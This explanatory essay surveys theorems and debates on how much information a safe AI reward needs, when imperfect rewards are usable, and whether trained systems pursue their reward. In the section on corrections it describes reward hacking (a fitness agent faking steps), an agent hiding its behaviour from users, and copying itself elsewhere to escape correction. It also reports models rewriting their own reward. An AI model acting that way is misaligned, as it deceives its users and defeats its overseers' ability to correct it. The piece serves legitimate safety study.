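Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference values. The *contemporary value* is what people can expect from the best policy anyone could choose without information about the environment or people's preferences. That policy may be simple or even random. The *primordial value* is what people can expect if a fully capable agent pursues a goal that contains no information about their preferences. The researchers expect the primordial value to be much lower than the contemporary value, because such an agent can change the world a great deal without regard for what people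 want. An agent causes a catastrophe if the average true value falls below a safety threshold between the two.

The bound concerns the *mutual information* between the specified and the true reward, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A safe reward must contain at least

(1/a) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here t is the safety threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward at that level. The *attainability* a is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the most attainable outcome.

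The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability t and one with probability b. To see why it is divided by attainability, suppose that outcomes fall into a million groups and that one outcome in 1,000 is safe. The agent will be able to reach only one group, and the designer does not know which. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest specified reward in that group, so for a threshold of 0.5, the reward must rank a safe outcome first in at least half of the groups.

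Identifying a safe outcome in one group takes about log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. Getting half of the groups right takes about 5 bits per group on average, and the designer saves another bit per group because it does not matter which groups she gets wrong. She therefore needs about 4 bits for each of a million groups.

| Baseline b | Attainability a | Bits per group | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
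| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.0 | 500 bytes |
| 0.001 | 1 in a million | 4.0 | 0.5 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 9.0 | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.001 | 1 in a trillion | 4.0 | 0.5 terabytes |

Half a megabyte is about the size of a novel stored as plain text. A reward learned entirely from choices between two answers would need at least four million choices, since each provides at most one bit. That would be expensive but not impossible. The bound becomes prohibitive only with more extreme values, and it depends far more on attainability than on the baseline. Making attainability 1,000 times smaller multiplies the requirement by 1,000, while the same change to the baseline only roughly doubles it.

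Marklund and colleagues think the values are extreme for a coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, since it includes every future prompt and log, and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the preferred ones prove unattainable. But it takes terabytes only to describe a particular outcome in full. The bound depends only on the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which is ten bits if one in 1,000 is safe. For the bound to reach a terabyte per outcome with a threshold of 0.5, the share of safe outcomes would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

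### What the bound assumes

The main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. Human values don't fit this assumption, because someone who dislikes finding a broken vase at ten o'clock will also dislike finding one at eleven, and a single rule can cover both.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known categories. All outcomes in a category have the same true reward, but the reward of one category gives no information about the reward of another. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the attainability of the most attainable category. They argue that grouping outcomes this way may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If every outcome in a category is attainable or none is, the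 category is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

That case is also extreme. If a category contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 percent. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, the bound falls from 4 million bits to just over 6 bits. Real categories presumably lie between these extremes, and the size of the bound depends heavily on where. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalization to future work.

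The theorems also assume that what people value is unrelated to what the agent can attain. They cover only rewards for outcomes, so they do not rule out a reward for an action, such as switching off immediately. That reward would be short and safe but useless. The bound makes it difficult to specify a reward that is safe when a highly capable agent pursues outcomes freely.

### Why limited capability can help

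In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that starts from policies that look equally good to someone with no information. The agent then maximizes

λ × (average specified reward) − (KL divergence from the starting policies),

where λ is the optimization pressure. If some of the starting policies are in fact better than others, then however few bits of information the designer can provide, some specified reward and some level of pressure will produce more true value than the starting policies do.

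The proof uses a specified reward that is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. At very low pressure, the noise averages out because it is as likely to inflate the reward of a good policy as a bad one, so the scaled-down copy still raises true value. At high pressure, the agent picks the policy with the highest specified reward, which may be the one whose reward the noise inflates most.

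The guaranteed improvement may be tiny. The proof shows that true value initially rises with λ at a rate equal to the strength of the faint copy times the variance in true value among the starting policies. If half of those policies are worth 0.6 and half 0.4, the variance is 0.01. With a copy one tenth as strong as the true reward, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 adds only about 0.0001 to true value. The theorem gives no way to find a level of pressure that produces a worthwhile gain, or to tell how close that level is to a dangerous one.

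Still, the theorem shows that an incomplete reward can be useful. It is consistent with the experiments in which the true reward rose before it fell, and it supports quantilizers and other methods that limit optimization. Marklund and colleagues consider the performance lost to such limits an important drawback.

### When one wrong state is enough

Cross and colleagues ask how accurate an agent's values must be to rule out the worst result. They call an agent's values catastrophic if unlimited optimization always leads to the state people value least. In their railway example, an agent valued three of four switch settings correctly but preferred a crash.

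They prove that if a world has N states and people consider none of them perfect, such values are possible whenever the permitted error rate is at least 1/N. This minimum is 25 percent for the railway's four settings and about 0.1 percent for the 1,024 settings of ten switches. At any lower error rate, the agent would have to be right about every state. The proof takes people's values and raises the value of the worst state to 1, the top of the scale. No other state is worth 1, so the agent chooses the worst one.

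Perfect states make this harder. Suppose letting both trains go straight were worth 1.0 instead of 0.9. Raising the crash to 1.0 would then only produce a tie, and the result would depend on how the agent broke the tie. To guarantee a crash, the agent would also have to undervalue the perfect setting, so two of the four values would have to be wrong. In general, if people value at least three levels of outcome and consider m states perfect, the error rate must allow m + 1 wrong states. This protection depends on both scales stopping at 1, because one error would be enough if the agent could value the crash at 2.

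In a second model, a state has continuous coordinates, such as the positions of objects. Cross and colleagues prove that in this model, catastrophic values exist for any human values and any positive error rate. They construct these catastrophic values by adding a narrow spike to people's values at the worst state. With six coordinates, a spike that spans 1 percent of each coordinate's range covers only a trillionth of the space, so random tests would almost never land on it.

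These theorems show that catastrophic values can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their spike as not particularly natural. They expect that if an accurate test leaves many possible value functions, the most natural ones will be well aligned.

A reward error that makes an agent choose the worst option can be possible but very unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that people value the best of 1,024 railway settings at 0.9, and that half of the settings are bad. Training assigns one randomly chosen setting a wrong value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent will choose that setting if its new value is above 0.9, which has a probability of 0.1. The chance that it chooses the worst setting is therefore 1/1,024 × 0.1, or about one in 10,000. The chance that it chooses any bad setting is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent.

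With ten wrong settings, the agent's values match people's in 99 percent of cases. But the chance that at least one wrong setting has a value above 0.9 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The highest-valued wrong setting is as likely to be bad as good, so the agent ends up with a bad setting about 33 percent of the time.

Real training tends to favour simple functions, so its errors are not random and narrow spikes may be less likely. Cross and colleagues considered using this tendency to estimate the probability of catastrophe. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function, so they would need to know more about which functions count as simple for a given training process.

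### What should count as a catastrophe

The two arguments use different standards for catastrophe. Cross and colleagues use the worst possible value as their standard for total catastrophe. In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues object to this standard. The worst possible value is what a capable agent would achieve if it deliberately tried to harm people, whereas the usual concern is an agent that causes harm as a by-product of pursuing some other goal.

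They also revise their own approach. An early version of the March paper defined catastrophe using the value that a maximally competent agent would achieve with an unrelated goal. They now consider this problematic because it makes the definition depend on what such an agent would do. A theory of catastrophe should itself explain whether an unrelated goal leads to disaster.

The new definition compares performance with the *baseline value*, which people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the *orthogonal value*. The latter is the value of a very simple sequence of states that has nothing to do with people's preferences, such as a new random arrangement of the world at every step. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if

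V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

Marklund and colleagues calculate both reference values for a small grid with one place people want to be near and another they want to avoid. The orthogonal value is 0, because a random position is as likely to be near one as the other. The baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of this comes from the good starting position people have already reached, and 3.7 from the improvements they would make without the agent. An agent that reduced the value to 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree 0.5, because it would undo half of those benefits.

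They also use Minecraft, a computer game in which players build structures out of blocks. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city. Filling the world with random blocks would destroy the city, which most people would recognize as a catastrophe in the game. If the player has a phobia of spiders, a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders would be even worse, but random blocks are very unlikely to form one. The orthogonal value therefore represents the loss of what people have built, and this loss doesn't require a malicious agent.

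The new definition leaves the mathematics of the March bound intact, but the word "catastrophe" now fits the theorem less well, because a reward could fail the theorem's threshold in a setting where the primordial value is not especially bad.

### Whether trained systems pursue their reward

The theorems assume an agent that chooses whatever scores highest under its specified reward. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents. In his view, a reward strengthens the internal processes that led to it, but the trained system will not necessarily pursue reward itself. The best policy under a reward function may therefore be a poor guide to what training produces.

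Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, points out that many people avoid addictive drugs because they do not want to become addicted, although the brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drugs. They act on values they have learned, even when a different action would bring more immediate reward. This is only partly reassuring, because some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks or changes the drug's effects, and an AI system that altered its own reward in a similar way would be hard for its developers to predict.

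Turner also questions whether developers need an exact reward. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarizes his argument that a common strategy creates serious, avoidable difficulties. In that strategy, developers capture what they want very precisely in a training objective and then try to make the system care only about that objective. A parent can raise a considerate child without first writing a formula for consideration, because the child does not have to maximize the parent's praise.

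As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually trained the language model Claude in ways that might lead it to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. Turner distinguishes this kind of reward-seeking from finding unintended ways to earn a reward, which he agrees frontier models often do. His objection therefore gives little reason to worry less about ordinary reward hacking. The boat in CoastRunners circled because training had reinforced circling, whether or not anything in its network represented points as a goal.

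Turner also considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Language models learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can reinforce any tendency they already have to think about rewards. Consistent with this, Apollo Research found that production reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking in versions of o3.

Some systems do maximize their reward directly. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* points to Monte Carlo tree search, which compares sequences of moves by their expected reward. The Go-playing program AlphaGo combined such a search with neural networks that identified promising moves. The commenter expects future AI systems to move in this direction. The theorems would apply more closely to such systems than to a language model that has finished training and no longer optimizes a reward. Marklund and colleagues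 acknowledge this difference in their March paper and call for research on when systems with fixed parameters are safe.

### Whether corrections arrive in time

A reward does not have to be complete from the start if people can correct it. Marklund and colleagues' bound applies only to a reward fixed in advance. They suggest that an agent could do better by receiving feedback on its behaviour, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and learning people's preferences from its surroundings. Four million bits are easier to supply over years of use, provided that no mistake in the meantime is irreversible.

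In 2025, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a plan of this kind, which Byrnes quotes at length. A neural network would combine measurements from the world into a reward suited to each user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would also adjust the reward based on how satisfied the user reported being. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human feedback to guide a large amount of learning from experience.

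Byrnes accepts that it works well today to train a system, watch what it does and fix the reward, and he expects this to keep working for some time. He argues that it will fail once systems can plan around the corrections. The fitness agent could earn reward by attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If it were capable enough, it could also foresee the user's objection and hide what it was doing. A system could also make later corrections useless, for example by copying itself to another computer.

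This argument depends on the system having an unwanted goal that it can pursue over a long period, and on its developers failing to notice before it can resist them. An incomplete reward alone doesn't imply either. But developers who rely on corrections need to detect mistakes and remain able to change the system.

In the comments on the post, one reader suggested that reward hacking might prevent systems from becoming that capable. If a flawed reward taught a system to write papers that only look good, developers would have to fix the reward before the system could do excellent research. Byrnes replied that people could wait to give a reward until they were sure the work had succeeded. Such rewards would be rare, but he expects more advanced systems to be able to learn from them. The commenter objected that relying on human graders would be slow and expensive, and would make it hard for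 systems to surpass human experts.

Both sides of the exchange agree that commercial pressure will lead developers to fix visible faults, but they disagree about whether those fixes will also remove the dangerous ones. A reward that depends on whether a paper's results hold up gives developers a reason to improve its measure of good research, but it doesn't show them what else the system might do to produce those results.

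### What language models already know

Language models absorb many human norms from their training text before reinforcement learning begins. This makes the information bound easier to meet, since the designer does not have to supply every bit herself. She may need only to direct the model to knowledge it already has.

Byrnes adds that this training affects behaviour as well as knowledge. A model that learns to predict how people write also learns to write as they do, so it inherits many human habits without a reward for each one. He therefore treats a language model's apparent kindness as some evidence that the model is not just pretending, though with several caveats. Turner also says that alignment seems much easier than he thought in mid-2022.

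Byrnes does not expect this advantage to extend to agents that learn mainly from experience. Such an agent could watch people and learn to predict when they will be kind, without becoming kind itself. He compares this with watching someone queue for ice cream. An observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream but has no reason to join unless he already wants some. People also have social instincts that make them want to fit in with those they like, and nobody yet knows how to write a reward that reproduces these instincts.

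Today's models fall between these two cases, because developers first train them on text and then use reinforcement learning. Byrnes wrote in April 2025 that misbehaviour was already increasing as reinforcement learning contributed more to models' abilities. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that a model that learned to hack its rewards in coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, even though it had the same knowledge of human values from its earlier training. Further training on a flawed reward can therefore weaken good habits that a model learned without a reward specifying them.

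A model that knows what people value also has no single correct answer where they disagree, and its judgement can depend on how a question is worded. An exact reward is therefore no more likely, but these limits are less of an obstacle to a safe reward, because people who disagree about many things may still agree that an agent should not cause a blackout.

### When an inexact reward is worth using

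Whether a better reward is worth its cost depends on how people will use the system. Suppose an office assistant saves its owner $50 on each task, but a fault in its reward causes a mistake in one task out of 100, and each mistake costs $1,000 to fix. The average loss is $10 per task, so the assistant is still worth using. Halving the number of mistakes would save $5 per task. If that took $200,000 of work on the reward, it would be worth the money for an assistant that does a million tasks, but not for one that does 10,000.

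A safer reward can therefore be worth the cost. A developer with many users can justify much more work on a reward than someone training a robot for one warehouse. But if customers or strangers bear most of the $1,000 in harm, the developer may stop improving the reward long before the total benefit of further work falls below its cost.

Rare disasters can reverse the calculation. If one task in a million caused $100 million of damage, the average loss would rise by $100 per task, and the assistant would no longer be worth using. Its owner could make the reward more accurate, but it might be easier to restrict the task. An assistant that can spend no more than $10,000 and has no access to critical equipment cannot do $100 million of damage by ordinary means. If these limits reduce the damage from that rare task to $10,000, the average loss from it falls to one cent per task.

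The owner should not rely on the one-in-a-million figure, however, because the assistant might find a way to earn reward by causing that damage on every task. The limit still helps, because the owner could switch the assistant off after losing $10,000 on the first such task. This requires that the limit hold even when the assistant could earn more by getting round it, and that the owner notice the first loss. An incomplete reward can be good enough for a bounded task that meets these conditions.
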